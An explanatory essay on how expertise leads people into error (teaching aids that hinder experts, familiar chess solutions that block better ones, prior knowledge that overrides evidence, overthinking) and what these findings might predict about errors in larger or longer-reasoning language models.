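# Human expertise failures as a guide to where capable language models go wrong

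## The expertise reversal effect and three ways skill can lead to error

Skilled people sometimes make mistakes that beginners avoid, partly because of their skill. A familiar method can keep them from seeing a better one, a strong expectation can outweigh the evidence, and extra thought can spoil a good first answer. Psychologists have studied such failures for decades. Researchers who test large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now report errors that look similar, and some of these errors get worse in larger models or in models that reason for longer. If the resemblance is real, the research on people could help developers predict where a capable model is likely to go wrong. Judging whether it is real requires knowing exactly what psychologists found in people, and one of the clearest findings comes from research on teaching.

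### When teaching aids stop helping

The expertise reversal effect is the finding that teaching aids that help beginners become unhelpful or harmful as learners gain knowledge. Slava Kalyuga, Paul Ayres, Paul Chandler and John Sweller described it in a 2003 article in *Educational Psychologist*. They claimed that once learners know enough to do without an example, a diagram or an explanation, it becomes redundant and can make learning worse.

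*Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* (Kalyuga, 2018) clarifies both words in the effect's name. "Expertise" means knowledge of the specific task, relative to other learners, so a student halfway through a course can count as an expert. "Reversal" means that the teaching method that works better for novices works worse for experts. Experts still usually do better than novices under every method that researchers compare.

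The usual explanation relies on cognitive load, the demand a task places on working memory. Working memory holds what a person is currently thinking about and has room for only a few items. Long-term memory stores organised knowledge, or schemas, which let a person get around this limit by handling many items as one. In Kalyuga's example, someone who already knows that 25 × 4 = 100 finds 25 × 25 × 4 much easier to work out mentally. Cognitive load theory separates the load from the material itself, which learning requires, from extraneous load, which comes from activity that contributes nothing to learning. Both use the same limited working memory.

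An explanation saves a novice from searching blindly, which reduces extraneous load. A more advanced learner already has a schema that does this, but still has to read the explanation, match it to existing knowledge and check that the two agree, which leaves less working memory for the material. Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller (2016), in *The expertise reversal effect is a variant of the more general element interactivity effect*, later treated the finding as one case of a broader principle that difficulty depends on how many elements a person must hold in mind at once, and that knowledge changes what counts as a single element.

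### Shakespeare with and without notes

An experiment on reading *Othello* shows the effect unusually clearly. For *Expertise reversal effect in using explanatory notes for readers of Shakespearean text*, Oksa, Kalyuga and Chandler (2009) took the 22-line speech that Othello gives before he kills Desdemona and rewrote it in plain modern English. They placed each rewritten line directly beneath the original, which made the notes hard to skip.

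The first readers were twenty Year 10 students at a Sydney high school who knew little or nothing of the play. The researchers used a pre-test to form two groups of ten with equal average scores, and gave the notes to only one group. The students had seven minutes to read the speech at least twice. They then rated its difficulty from 1 to 9 and answered ten questions. Seven questions were about details in a line or two, such as how Othello describes Desdemona's skin. The other three were about the speech as a whole. For one of these, students had to list as many signs of Othello's love for Desdemona as they could.

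The researchers then repeated the procedure with 22 actors, directors, teachers and academics in Australia and the United Kingdom who all worked with Shakespeare's plays and had recently used *Othello*. The averages were as follows.

| Readers | Text | Detail questions (of 10) | Whole-speech questions (of 12) | Rated difficulty (1–9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | With notes | 5.50 | 5.40 | 3.70 |
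| Novices | Without notes | 3.20 | 3.40 | 5.40 |
| Experts | With notes | 6.00 | 4.91 | 6.55 |
| Experts | Without notes | 8.36 | 9.55 | 1.73 |

On the whole-speech questions, novices scored two marks higher with the notes than without them, while experts scored more than four and a half marks lower. Experts with notes even scored half a mark below the teenagers with notes. That runs against Kalyuga's general rule, but such a small difference between groups of ten and eleven people could easily be chance.

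Interviews with the experts gave some evidence of the cause. Seven of the eleven who had notes described checking them against their own understanding, and seven mentioned losing the flow of the speech. One, who knew the speech nearly by heart, kept being interrupted by the notes. Experts who had only the original text talked about its imagery, its rhythm and how an actor might stage it. These comments and the difficulty ratings fit the cognitive load account. But the notes gave only one meaning for each ambiguous image, and two experts disagreed with what they read. Some of the harm may therefore have come from notes that experts thought wrong or superficial, and the experiment cannot separate that from the effect of reading what they already knew.

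Researchers also cannot randomly assign people to become Shakespeare experts. The novices and experts differed in age, motivation and much else, so something other than expertise might explain the reversal. Creating the expertise in the laboratory can reduce this problem. *The expertise reversal effect* (2011) reports an experiment on 104 students who had no experience of gradient descent, a mathematical method for finding the lowest value of a function in small steps. The experimenters randomly assigned students to receive instruction as novices or as relative experts, and to see animations with or without explanatory text. The text raised novices' scores and lowered experts' scores, both for remembering the material and for applying it to new problems. Differences in cognitive load explained the result better than differences in overall motivation, which weakens the suggestion that experts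 do worse because familiar material bores them.

*The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (2012) reports more mixed results from a similar experiment with 93 students learning about statistical data analysis. The reversal appeared when students had to apply what they had learned, but not when they only had to remember it.

### How large and how reliable the effect is

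Psychologists distinguish full reversals from partial ones. In a full reversal, the aid measurably helps novices and measurably harms experts, as in the *Othello* study. In a partial reversal, the aid's benefit depends on the learner's knowledge, but one group shows no clear difference between methods. For example, the aid might help novices and make no detectable difference to experts. Partial reversals are more common. The distinction matters to teachers because an aid that no longer helps only wastes a little time, while a harmful one should be removed.

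The best estimate of the expertise reversal effect's average size comes from a 2025 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod. It covered 176 effect sizes from 60 experimental studies with 5,924 participants, according to Malamed's *Novice Versus Expert Design Strategies*. Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* gives the main results as values of *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. More support raised the scores of learners with little prior knowledge (*d* = 0.505) and lowered the scores of learners with a lot (*d* = −0.428). Both effects are of medium size, though the benefit to novices is somewhat larger.

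The *Othello* result looks extreme by comparison. On the whole-speech questions, experts with and without notes differed by nearly three standard deviations, about seven times the pooled figure for knowledgeable learners. The subject was also literature, even though the meta-analysis found a weaker effect in languages and the humanities than in other subjects. The study is more useful for showing how the effect can arise than for estimating how much harm an ordinary teaching aid does.

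Individual studies do not always agree with the average. *The Effects of Question Prompts and Worked Examples*, a study of science teaching in primary schools, calls the findings on the effect contradictory and cites a case in which worked examples (problems with the solution written out) helped students who already knew more the most. Some studies may have failed to find a reversal because of their method. *The influence of the order and congruency*, a paper on learning from correct and incorrect worked examples, notes that several such studies split their students into "novices" and "experts" at the midpoint of a pre-test. Such a split makes a real difference harder to detect, and it means little when everyone in the sample knows about the same amount.

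### Three ways skill can lead to error

In the *Othello* study, the experts were harmed by an aid that someone else had added, not by their skill alone. Given only the text, they scored nearly three times as high as the novices on the whole-speech questions. Other failures are more directly related to skill, and a broader definition of expertise failure includes any task on which more skill or more thought is associated with worse results.

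In *Educational Implications of Expertise Reversal Effects in Learning and Performance*, Kalyuga, Rikers and Paas (2012) brought together research on such failures from medicine, technical training and sport. Medical students in some situations recall the details of specific cases better than experienced doctors do. In sport, novices perform well when they concentrate on technique and accuracy, while experts do worse under those conditions and better when they have to be quick. Kalyuga and his colleagues looked for common origins, but the causes may differ from one task to the next. Three of these causes bear most directly on language models.

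The first way skill can lead to error is through an entrenched pattern. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution comes to mind first and keeps people from finding a better one. For example, a commuter who has driven the same way to work for ten years may never notice that a new road has made another route quicker, because the old route works and nothing prompts a search for an alternative. Experiments have shown the effect even in strong chess players.

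Overreliance on priors differs in that the evidence is in plain view. A prior is what a person or a model expects before looking at the details of the case. Writers who proofread their own work often overlook a repeated or missing word because they see what the sentence should say instead of what is on the page. Such expectations usually help, and fluent reading would be impossible without them, but they cause errors when a case looks typical and is not.

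Excess deliberation causes errors in almost the opposite way. Deliberation means explicit thinking, usually in words, before answering. Someone who could have spelled "necessary" correctly without thinking about it may stop to consider whether it has one *c* or two, and then choose the wrong spelling.

These mechanisms lead to different predictions about the effect of thinking for longer. A few minutes with a map could help the commuter, and a slow second reading could help the writer, but more thought causes the speller's errors. We can therefore predict little about what a longer-reasoning model will do from the claim that skill leads to error unless we know which mechanism is at work. The *Othello* experts come closest to excess deliberation, since their cross-checking was additional mental work, but the page layout more or less forced it on them.

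### What a language model is

A language model is a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce more text. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the model is given the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training procedure compares this prediction with the actual text and adjusts the model's parameters, the numerical strengths of the connections inside it, to make its predictions slightly better. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Developers then refine the model in post-training, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer or correct answers to mathematical problems, which a program can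 check.

Learning to predict text gives a model something very like priors. If a phrase or puzzle appears thousands of times in the training text, nearly always with the same continuation, the model will assign that continuation a high probability. This is usually right, and it is one reason models know so much. But the model might go wrong on a problem that resembles a famous one and has a different answer.

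Scale is the size of a model and its training, measured in parameters, data or computation. The largest training runs in 2025 probably used more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, according to the assessment covered in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards*. For years, most improvement came from making models and their training runs larger.

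People use a trained model by giving it a prompt, which may be a question, an instruction, a document, or a mixture of these. The model continues this text, so the wording can change the answer. A user can also include help in the prompt, such as worked examples or advice on how to tackle the problem. Prompts like these are the closest equivalent to the notes under Othello's speech, and some of them help weaker models but hinder stronger ones.

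Models can also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained to produce a long chain of thought. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares the answers of two models to a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answered directly chose a sugar cube and then explained away the word "dark". A reasoning model went through the clues, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and chose the coffee bean. Chains of thought have brought large gains in mathematics, programming and science, but they can also become repetitive or stray off topic.

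Greater scale and longer reasoning, measured by the number of tokens a model produces before its answer, both tend to improve results. Inverse scaling is the exception, where performance on a task falls as scale or reasoning length increases. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on tasks where larger models had earlier done worse than smaller ones. Longer reasoning caused little or no decline on those tasks, and the researchers had to design new ones to find cases where it hurt performance. "More capable" can therefore mean at least two things, and a task that exposes a weakness in larger models may not cause problems for models that reason for longer.

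### Four tests for a counterpart

A determined reader of psychology can find a human parallel for nearly any mistake a language model makes. To use human failures to predict model failures, we need a stricter standard. A model failure counts as a counterpart of a human one to the extent that it passes four tests.

1. *Contrast.* A controlled comparison has to show the error. A single wrong answer may mean only that the problem was hard. Oksa and colleagues could attribute the experts' low scores to the notes because a similar group read the same speech without them. For models, the comparison may vary the prompt, the size of the model or its reasoning length. It may also use a paired case, meaning two nearly identical problems that differ in one detail, which changes the right answer. A model that solves the well-known version and gives the same answer to the altered one has probably relied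 on familiarity.

2. *Persistence.* The error has to persist or grow as models become more capable or reason for longer. Plenty of errors disappear with the next generation of models, and those are closer to a beginner's mistakes. Growth is stronger evidence than persistence, but either can be hard to establish, because a new model usually differs from the old one in its training data and post-training as well as its scale. Comparisons within a single family of models are easier to interpret.

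3. *Direction.* People have to err in the same direction under the same manipulation. It is not enough that people and models both do badly on a task. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (2026) shows how a plausible parallel can fail here. The experiment concerned teaching a learner about a network of linked points, some worth more than others. In one condition, the teacher first had to mark three links that the learner might not know. This extra step improved people's teaching. Language models carried out the step reliably, yet their teaching showed no consistent improvement. Another version, in which the teacher marked links to high-value points, moved people towards simple rules of thumb. It made several models teach worse, without a comparable shift across the models as a whole. Someone who had used the human results to predict the models' behaviour would have been wrong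 on both counts.

4. *Cause.* There has to be some evidence that the error arises in a similar way. For the *Othello* experts, that evidence came from difficulty ratings and interviews. Researchers can read a model's chain of thought, examine its internal computations or change its training data, though a chain of thought is not a dependable record of how the model reached its answer. This is the hardest test to pass. The cognitive load account, for example, depends on a working memory that holds only a few items, and a language model can take in a prompt of many thousands of words at once. A redundant note might still lower a model's score, but the explanation would probably have to be a different one. Without evidence of a shared cause, a match in behaviour supports predictions only for conditions close to those that researchers have already tried.

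## Experiments on experts misled by familiar solutions and prior knowledge

In the classic demonstration of the Einstellung effect, in 1942, the American psychologist Abraham Luchins asked volunteers, none of them experts, to solve puzzles about water jugs. Two of the puzzles appear in Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One*. In one, the volunteers had to measure out exactly 100 units of water using three imaginary jugs with capacities of 21, 127 and 3 units. They could fill and empty the jugs as often as they liked, but had to fill them to the brim each time. The solution is to fill the 127-unit jug, then pour from it to fill the 21-unit jug once and the 3-unit jug twice, which leaves 100 units (127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100).

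After giving volunteers five puzzles that could be solved by the same method, Luchins gave them jugs of 23, 49 and 3 units and asked them to measure out 20. The practised method still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but filling the 23-unit jug and pouring off 3 is much simpler. *Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports that over 80% of the volunteers missed the shortcut. Since the long method gives the right answer, sticking with it is not obviously foolish.

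A further puzzle was a stricter test because only the short method could solve it. With jugs of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25, for example, the practised method gives 42, while 28 − 3 gives the answer. On this kind of puzzle, 64% of the practised volunteers failed, and many said no solution existed. Only 5% failed in a control group that had skipped the practice puzzles.

Solving five puzzles did not make Luchins's participants experts, and he had chosen the puzzles so that one method always worked. Experts learn from thousands of more varied cases, and Bilalić and colleagues describe two views of how this affects them. Research on how skills become automatic suggests that experts should be rigid, because a well-practised response starts by itself and is hard to stop. Research on expert memory suggests that they should be flexible, because they notice finer differences between cases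 and know more ways to respond to them.

### Two ways to checkmate

Chess is well suited to comparing these views because players have ratings based on their results against opponents of known strength. The ratings have an average of 1500 and a standard deviation of 200, so researchers can measure fairly precisely how far a player is above average.

In 1990, the Finnish psychologist Pertti Saariluoma gave six chess players positions that contained both a familiar winning idea and a better, less familiar one. They chose the familiar idea 67% of the time and the better one 11% of the time. Another six players of similar strength saw the same positions with one piece changed so that the familiar idea no longer worked, and they found the better one 69% of the time. But most of the players were relatively weak, and Saariluoma had told them to find checkmate as fast as possible, which left little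 time to reconsider.

Bilalić and colleagues wanted stronger chess players and a more careful control. They recruited 34 players, ranging from Candidate Masters, who are about three standard deviations above the average rated player, to Grand Masters. Each player looked at a position on a laptop and thought aloud while searching for White's shortest way to win, with no time limit.

The position contained two forced checkmates. One was a five-move smothered mate, a sequence that young players learn early. White gives up the queen to draw an enemy rook onto the king's last escape square, and a knight then delivers checkmate. The other checkmate took only three moves but relied on a less familiar idea.

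Players who missed the shorter mate then saw a control position, identical except that one black bishop stood on a different square. The bishop now guarded a square the knight needed, so smothered mate no longer worked, but the three-move mate still did. A separate group of 24 weaker players saw only the control position.

| Rank | Standard deviations above average | Players | Found the three-move mate when both mates were possible | Found it when it was the only mate |
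|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Master | 5.5 | 6 | 100% | not shown |
| International Master | 5 | 6 | 50% | 100% |
| Master | 4 | 11 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Master | 3 | 11 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | 8 | not shown | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | 8 | not shown | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | 8 | not shown | 0% |

All 34 strong players noticed the smothered mate first, and all of them then looked for a shorter solution. None of the Candidate Masters found the three-move mate. Every one of them found it when the bishop stood on a different square, so they had the knowledge they needed. But 12 other strong players, who saw both solutions and were asked to guess the results, predicted that 59% of Candidate Masters and 74% of Masters would find the shorter one.

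### What a familiar solution costs

The table also gives a rough measure of how much the familiar mate impaired these players. International Masters did about as well with both mates on the board (50%) as Class A players did with only one (63%). Masters (18%) were similarly close to Class B players (13%), and Candidate Masters and Class C players were both at zero. On this one problem, having a familiar solution in view made experts perform like players three standard deviations below them. In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, a later review of their work, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet put the chance of losing to someone that much weaker at close to zero.

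The groups were tiny, however. Half of the International Masters is three people, and 13% of the Class B players is one. The match at zero is even weaker evidence, because two groups that both score nothing may differ a good deal in ability. A second experiment, with 36 new experts, gives stronger evidence for the estimate. It used four harder positions and one easy one, with the more natural instruction to find the best move within five minutes. On the four harder positions, International Masters and Grand Masters together found the best move 92% of the time when a familiar alternative was present, against 91% for Class A players when it was absent. The other pairs were 69% against 66%, and 35% against 47%. The estimate is again about three standard deviations.

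These results give some support to both sides of the argument about expert rigidity. A familiar solution kept extremely good chess players from finding a shorter one that they were able to find, but it blocked stronger players less. In the first experiment, a drop of 100 rating points cut the odds of finding the shorter mate by a factor of 3.67. Knowing less did not help weaker players either. The researchers tried the two-mate position on some players below Candidate Master, and all of them missed the shorter mate.

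The Grand Masters' perfect score of six out of six may be partly luck. The researchers fitted a curve to all the players' results, and on that curve an average Grand Master has a 64% chance of finding the shorter mate. In the second experiment, the strongest group missed the best move in a quarter of attempts at one position.

Whether the effect grows or shrinks with skill matters more for predicting language models' errors than how large it is. If models resembled chess players, familiar solutions would mislead them less as they improved. An error of this kind that grew with scale would pass the persistence test from the previous section, but the chess experiments would not have predicted it.

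### Why the strongest players escape

Seeing the better solution first can explain at most part of the Grand Masters' advantage. In the first experiment, everyone saw smothered mate first. In the second, the strongest group spotted the best move immediately in half of all cases, compared with 9% for Candidate Masters. But in three of the harder positions, International Masters and Grand Masters who had not seen the best move at once still found it in 11 out of 12 cases, compared with 11 out of 32 for Candidate Masters.

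Bilalić and colleagues suggest that players first retrieve a solution from memory and then search briefly for a better one. The strongest players have the rarer idea more firmly in memory, so it comes to mind during that search. The researchers reject greater effort as the explanation because, in the first experiment, Grand Masters spent a median of seven seconds finding the shorter mate, while Candidate Masters spent eight seconds looking for it before giving up.

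But the Candidate Masters also spent little time searching. They had stopped after eight seconds in the original position, but needed 120 seconds on average to find the three-move mate in the control position. Part of their failure may therefore have come from stopping early, as people reasonably do when they already have an answer that works. The experiment did not test how many would have succeeded if someone had told them that a shorter mate existed and made them look for another two minutes.

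In Bilalić and colleagues' third experiment, a familiar reason for rejecting a plan misled chess players. Twelve specialists in one line of play saw three similar positions. In the first, a well-known plan was correct. In the second, a bishop on a different square made the plan a mistake, as all twelve knew. In the third, the bishop was still on that square, but a knight had also moved, which made the plan correct again. Four of the five Grand Masters solved the third position. None of the seven weaker specialists did, though most of them mentioned the right plan before rejecting it. They had learned an exception and applied it where it no longer held. This error is subtler than repeating a favourite move, and it would be easy to mistake for careful thinking.

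### What the players looked at

Thinking aloud shows only what players believe they are doing. In *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008), the same researchers, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, tracked players' eye movements. One group of Candidate Masters saw the position with two mates, and again none of them found the shorter one. Another group saw only the control position, and all of them solved it. This comparison is cleaner than in the first experiment, where players saw the control position after studying the position with two mates.

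The players whose position contained two mates said they had found smothered mate and were looking for a quicker solution. Yet they kept looking at the squares and pieces involved in smothered mate, and spent little time on the squares that mattered for the shorter solution. Players in the control group at first divided their attention evenly between the two sets of squares, then began to concentrate on the right ones shortly before they announced the answer.

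Players had trouble believing they had missed the quick mate. When the researchers told five of them it had been available all along, one replied, "No, it is impossible", and insisted that the first position must have been a different problem. The familiar idea also kept interfering after it no longer worked. Experts who saw the control position after the original took 78 seconds to find the mate, about twice as long as comparable experts who saw the control position first (37 seconds), even though they had already had time to study an almost identical board.

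This evidence suggests that a person's first idea directs their attention to whatever fits it, so they can sincerely search for alternatives while looking in the wrong place. Bilalić and colleagues believe the same mechanism may explain many other errors, including missed medical diagnoses, but the chess experiments do not test that.

Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, looked for conditions that weaken the effect. They gave 17 expert and 17 novice club players four positions that each resembled a well-known checkmate, but a defending piece prevented it. The best move was always in another part of the board. The familiar move was still quite good in one position, but in the other three it was a blunder that lost pieces or badly weakened White's position. They included eight other problems to hide the purpose of the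 experiment.

When the familiar move was good but not best, eight of the 17 experts and eight of the 17 novices chose it, even though the experts were better players overall. When it was a blunder, no expert chose it and most novices avoided it. Only one position had a familiar move that was good but not best, though, and a novice who avoided the familiar move had not necessarily found the best one.

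The eye movements matched the earlier findings. Experts and novices who chose the familiar move kept looking at that corner of the board until they answered, while the nine experts who found a better move gradually looked elsewhere. Sheridan and Reingold also point out that time spent looking at an area does not by itself show that someone is stuck. Players may return to a corner because the old idea still influences them, or to work out how a new move will affect the pieces there. The successful experts made shorter and more frequent visits, which suggests planning.

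Sheridan and Reingold's explanation is that a blunder gives the player feedback, whereas a decent move gives no reason to keep searching. One of the positions Bilalić and colleagues used complicates this. The familiar move lost by force, yet it was the first move every player noticed. Only 13% of Candidate Masters found the best move, and the strongest players did worse on this position than on any other. A bad familiar move seems to stop attracting players only when they can see why it is bad.

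### Baseball fans and word puzzles

In all these chess problems the players had to find a better move, but relying too much on prior knowledge can also cause errors when the evidence is in plain view. In a 1949 experiment, Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed people playing cards, which almost everyone knows well. Some of the cards had the wrong colour, such as a black three of hearts. People needed much longer to identify these cards correctly than normal ones, and even when they had a full second to look, many reported an ordinary red three of hearts.

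Most research on experts misled by their knowledge compares people who know a lot about a subject with people who know little. These comparisons need care because experts may do worse than novices or just make the same mistake. The task may also fall outside the experts' field, which was Bilalić and colleagues' main objection to several well-known studies.

Their objection applies to a series of experiments on baseball knowledge. *Negative Effects of Domain Knowledge on Creative Problem Solving* (Wiley, 1997) used puzzles in which people see three words and have to find a fourth that forms a phrase with each. For "blue", "knife" and "cottage", the answer is "cheese". In some puzzles, the first word could be part of a baseball term. "Plate", for example, suggests "home plate", where the batter stands. If the next words are "broken" and "rest", the answer is "home". If they are "broken" and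 "shot", "home" fits the first two words but not the third, and the answer is "glass". These are paired cases as defined in the previous section, because changing a single word changes the answer.

The puzzle's words appeared one at a time, so a baseball fan had several seconds to settle on "home" before the third word ruled it out. A quiz divided 24 American students into two equal groups by their knowledge of baseball. Each group solved 50% of the puzzles unrelated to baseball. On the misleading puzzles, students who knew less about baseball solved 40%, and those who knew more solved only 15%. The knowledgeable group also gave more wrong answers that came from baseball (31% against 11%), although that difference could have been due to chance.

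Knowing more about baseball did not help even when the baseball answer was correct. The two groups scored 38% and 40% on those puzzles, probably because people can think of "home plate" without being fans. Wiley checked that all the students recognised the terms. The groups differed in how strongly "home" came to mind, or in how hard it was to set aside.

These results are some of the clearest cases of knowledgeable people doing worse than others. However, the task was outside their field, since following baseball does not make people good at word puzzles. They were not really experts either, since anyone who answered 15 of the 45 quiz questions correctly counted as knowledgeable, and the highest score was 32. Wiley cautioned that the experiments did not test whether experts get stuck on creative problems within their own subject.

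A second experiment, with 40 people, repeated the main result and was also designed to test how the fixation might be broken. Half of the participants first did a memory task that made them think of the misleading answers. Among people who knew little about baseball, this lowered scores on the misleading puzzles from 46% to 32%, close to those of the knowledgeable group. It did not measurably lower the scores of people who knew a lot, presumably because they were already thinking of the wrong answers.

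Everyone then tried the puzzles again, either immediately or after ten minutes of other work. The break helped people with little baseball knowledge, but those with more knowledge improved more without it. Wiley concluded that a break lets a recently suggested idea fade, whereas an expert's own knowledge brings the wrong answer back whenever the problem reappears. The detailed figures only partly support this explanation. Among knowledgeable people who had not done the memory task, the break made almost no difference to the misleading puzzles. It reduced improvement mainly on the neutral puzzles, where baseball knowledge should not matter. Each condition also had only about five people.

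### When the rules change

Bridge offers a more direct test, because experts can play a game very close to the one they know. In 1989 Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg had experts and novices play against a computer under altered rules. Changes to the game's appearance troubled novices more, while changes to its deeper structure troubled experts more. Wiley (1998), in *Expertise as mental set*, lists the study among cases in which novices do better than experts, and says that the experts found it harder to adapt to a new bidding procedure. Bilalić and colleagues, however, point out that the experts still beat the novices at the altered game, even though they lost more of their skill, because they started with much more.

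Whether altered bridge lies within a bridge player's field is debatable. Bilalić and colleagues regard it as a different game in which nobody is yet an expert. That seems too strict as a general principle, since many professionals, such as accountants, work under rules that change regularly. Wiley describes a 1991 experiment by Marchant and colleagues in which accountants and novices read about a tax law that disallowed certain standard business deductions. The expert accountants were less likely than the novices to apply the new information correctly. Of the studies discussed here, this one comes closest to what people usually mean when they say that an expert's assumptions outweighed the facts, because the experts did worse in their own field with the relevant evidence in front of them.

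Experts can also contradict themselves when the context of a problem changes. Stephan Lewandowsky and Kim Kirsner reported in 2000 that expert bushfire fighters reversed their forecast of a fire's spread, a task clearly within their field, when the researchers presented the problem in a different context. Only the most senior expert in the study solved the problem that confused the rest, which resembles the pattern among the chess players. As Bilalić and colleagues describe it, the study compared more and less senior experts, so it does not show that experts did worse than novices.

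### The waitresses at the Oktoberfest

*The Price of Expertise* (Hecht and Proffitt, 1995) provides the most quotable evidence that experience can make people worse at a task, but its finding has not held up. Hecht and Proffitt showed people a drawing of a tilted glass and asked them to draw the surface of the water inside. The surface stays horizontal however far the glass tilts, but many adults draw it at an angle. The participants were 20 waitresses from Munich's Oktoberfest, each with more than five years of experience, and 20 bartenders, along with housewives, bus drivers and students.

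Only 32.5% of the waitresses and bartenders drew the line within five degrees of horizontal, compared with 52.5% of the housewives and bus drivers. Hecht and Proffitt suggested that people who carry drinks for a living learn to watch the liquid relative to the rim of the glass to avoid spills, and that this habit misleads them when they have to judge its surface relative to the ground. This explanation was plausible, and more experienced waitresses did make larger errors, but most of the difference between the groups came from the men. Eight bartenders answered correctly, compared with 15 bus drivers, while the women's scores were close, at five waitresses and six housewives.

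Two years later, Vasta, Rosenberg and colleagues (1997) repeated the comparison in North America in *Experience and the Water-Level Task Revisited*. They matched bartenders and waiting staff more closely with sales and clerical workers for age, sex and education, and found the opposite result, with the people who served drinks being more accurate.

In *A Replication Examining Occupational Experience and Performance on the Water-Level Task*, Tenney, Rochford and colleagues (2026) returned to the Oktoberfest to test the effect again. They published their hypotheses and methods before collecting any data, and Hecht and Proffitt's team commented on the materials. The analysis included 370 of the 407 people recruited in Germany. Servers and bartenders were correct 59% of the time and the comparison group 51%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The average errors were almost identical,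 at 9.2 and 9.5 degrees. The sample was large enough to give a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one.

The researchers could recruit only 20 bus drivers, so the new comparison group consisted almost entirely of students. This was not ideal, but adjusting for age, sex and education did not change the result. Tenney and colleagues also noticed that the servers seemed less worried about spilling beer than about putting the heavy glasses down quickly, which casts doubt on the original explanation as well.

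Serving drinks probably neither helps nor hurts much on this task. Drawing a water level isn't part of a server's work, so the original result, even if correct, would be weak evidence about how experts perform in their own field. Yet researchers in management, marketing and education have cited the 1995 study as evidence that experience can impair performance, often without mentioning an early replication that found the opposite.

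### Remembering what was never there

Experts usually remember material from their field better than novices do, but they can do worse when a test asks for the exact wording. In a 1984 study by Arkes and Freedman, which Wiley summarises, people read a story about baseball and then had to pick out the sentences it had contained. People who knew a lot about baseball were more likely to wrongly choose sentences that meant the same thing as the originals or that followed from the story. They had understood the text well enough to fill in what it left out, and then could not tell their additions from the original.

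Other fields show similar effects. According to Wiley's review, expert programmers are worse than novices at recognising programs they have analysed. Experienced doctors can be worse than trainees at recalling case details, though they diagnose more accurately. Radiologists remember abnormal X-rays better than novices do, but normal ones worse.

The experts in these studies did worse than less experienced people on material from the experts' own field. The test was artificial, though, because a radiologist has good reason to remember a shadow on a lung but little reason to remember one healthy chest among hundreds. Keeping the meaning and dropping the detail usually makes experts efficient. It becomes a problem when the exact words matter, as in a contract or a witness statement, and the expert feels as sure about the parts that came from general knowledge as about the parts they remember.

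People who consider themselves knowledgeable may also claim to know things that do not exist. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) asked people how much they knew about finance and how familiar they were with financial concepts, some of them made up. The more people thought they knew about finance, the more of the made-up concepts they claimed to recognise, regardless of how much they actually knew. The effect was specific to the subject, so people who thought they knew a lot about biology claimed to recognise made-up biology terms.

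*Overclaiming* (Bownds, 2015) describes another experiment in the series, in which researchers changed how expert people felt by giving some an easy geography quiz and others a difficult one. Those who took the easy quiz had reason to think well of their knowledge, and they were more likely to say they had heard of places that do not exist. Because such a quiz changes people's confidence without teaching them much geography, the result is good evidence that the confidence itself causes some of the false claims.

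Later work by the same researchers suggests that, despite these results, real expertise protects people from claiming knowledge they don't have. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024), in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, separated what people knew from what they thought they knew. People with more real knowledge were less likely to claim familiarity with invented terms, while people who rated their own knowledge highly were more likely to. Real knowledge gave the most protection to those who rated their knowledge highly. In their own field, true experts did better than novices at this task, and the people most at risk were those who felt like experts without knowing very much.

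## Experiments on people who do worse when they think more

In the chess experiments on familiar solutions, some players may have stopped thinking too soon. Psychologists have also studied people who do worse because they think too much. This research falls into two groups, which support different conclusions about expertise. In the first, researchers study skilled performers, mostly in sport, and claim that thinking harms them because they are skilled. In the second, researchers study ordinary volunteers doing tasks that nobody has been specially trained for, such as recognising a stranger's face.

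### Golfers under pressure

The best-known example among skilled performers is choking under pressure. DeCaro, Thomas and colleagues (2011) use the term for people who perform below their actual abilities because they badly want to succeed. Psychologists have two main explanations. According to explicit monitoring theories, pressure makes people attend to the steps of a skill that normally runs automatically, which disrupts it. According to distraction theories, pressure makes people worry, which takes up working memory they need for the task. Choking is a case of thinking too much only if the first explanation is right, since under the second the performer is thinking too little about the task.

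In 2001 Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr of Michigan State University tried to tell the two explanations apart. As Scientific American reported, they had 54 student novices practise golf putting until they were highly skilled. One group practised normally, and a second practised while doing a distracting task. The experimenters filmed the third group and said a golf professional would criticise their performance, which made them self-conscious. All three then putted under low and high pressure. Practising with a distraction should protect people from choking if distraction causes it, and practising in front of a camera should protect them if self-consciousness does. The filmed group held up under pressure and the other two got worse, which supports explicit monitoring.

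Pressure changes several things at once, so a cleaner test leaves it out and tells people what to attend to. Beilock, Carr and colleagues (2002), in *When Paying Attention Becomes Counterproductive*, did this with 21 students who had at least two years' experience on high-school golf teams or a handicap below 8. In each condition, the students took 20 putts at a square of red tape 1.2 to 1.5 metres away. In one condition, they had to say "stop" at the exact moment the club finished its follow-through. In the other, they listened to recorded tones and said "tone" whenever they heard a particular one.

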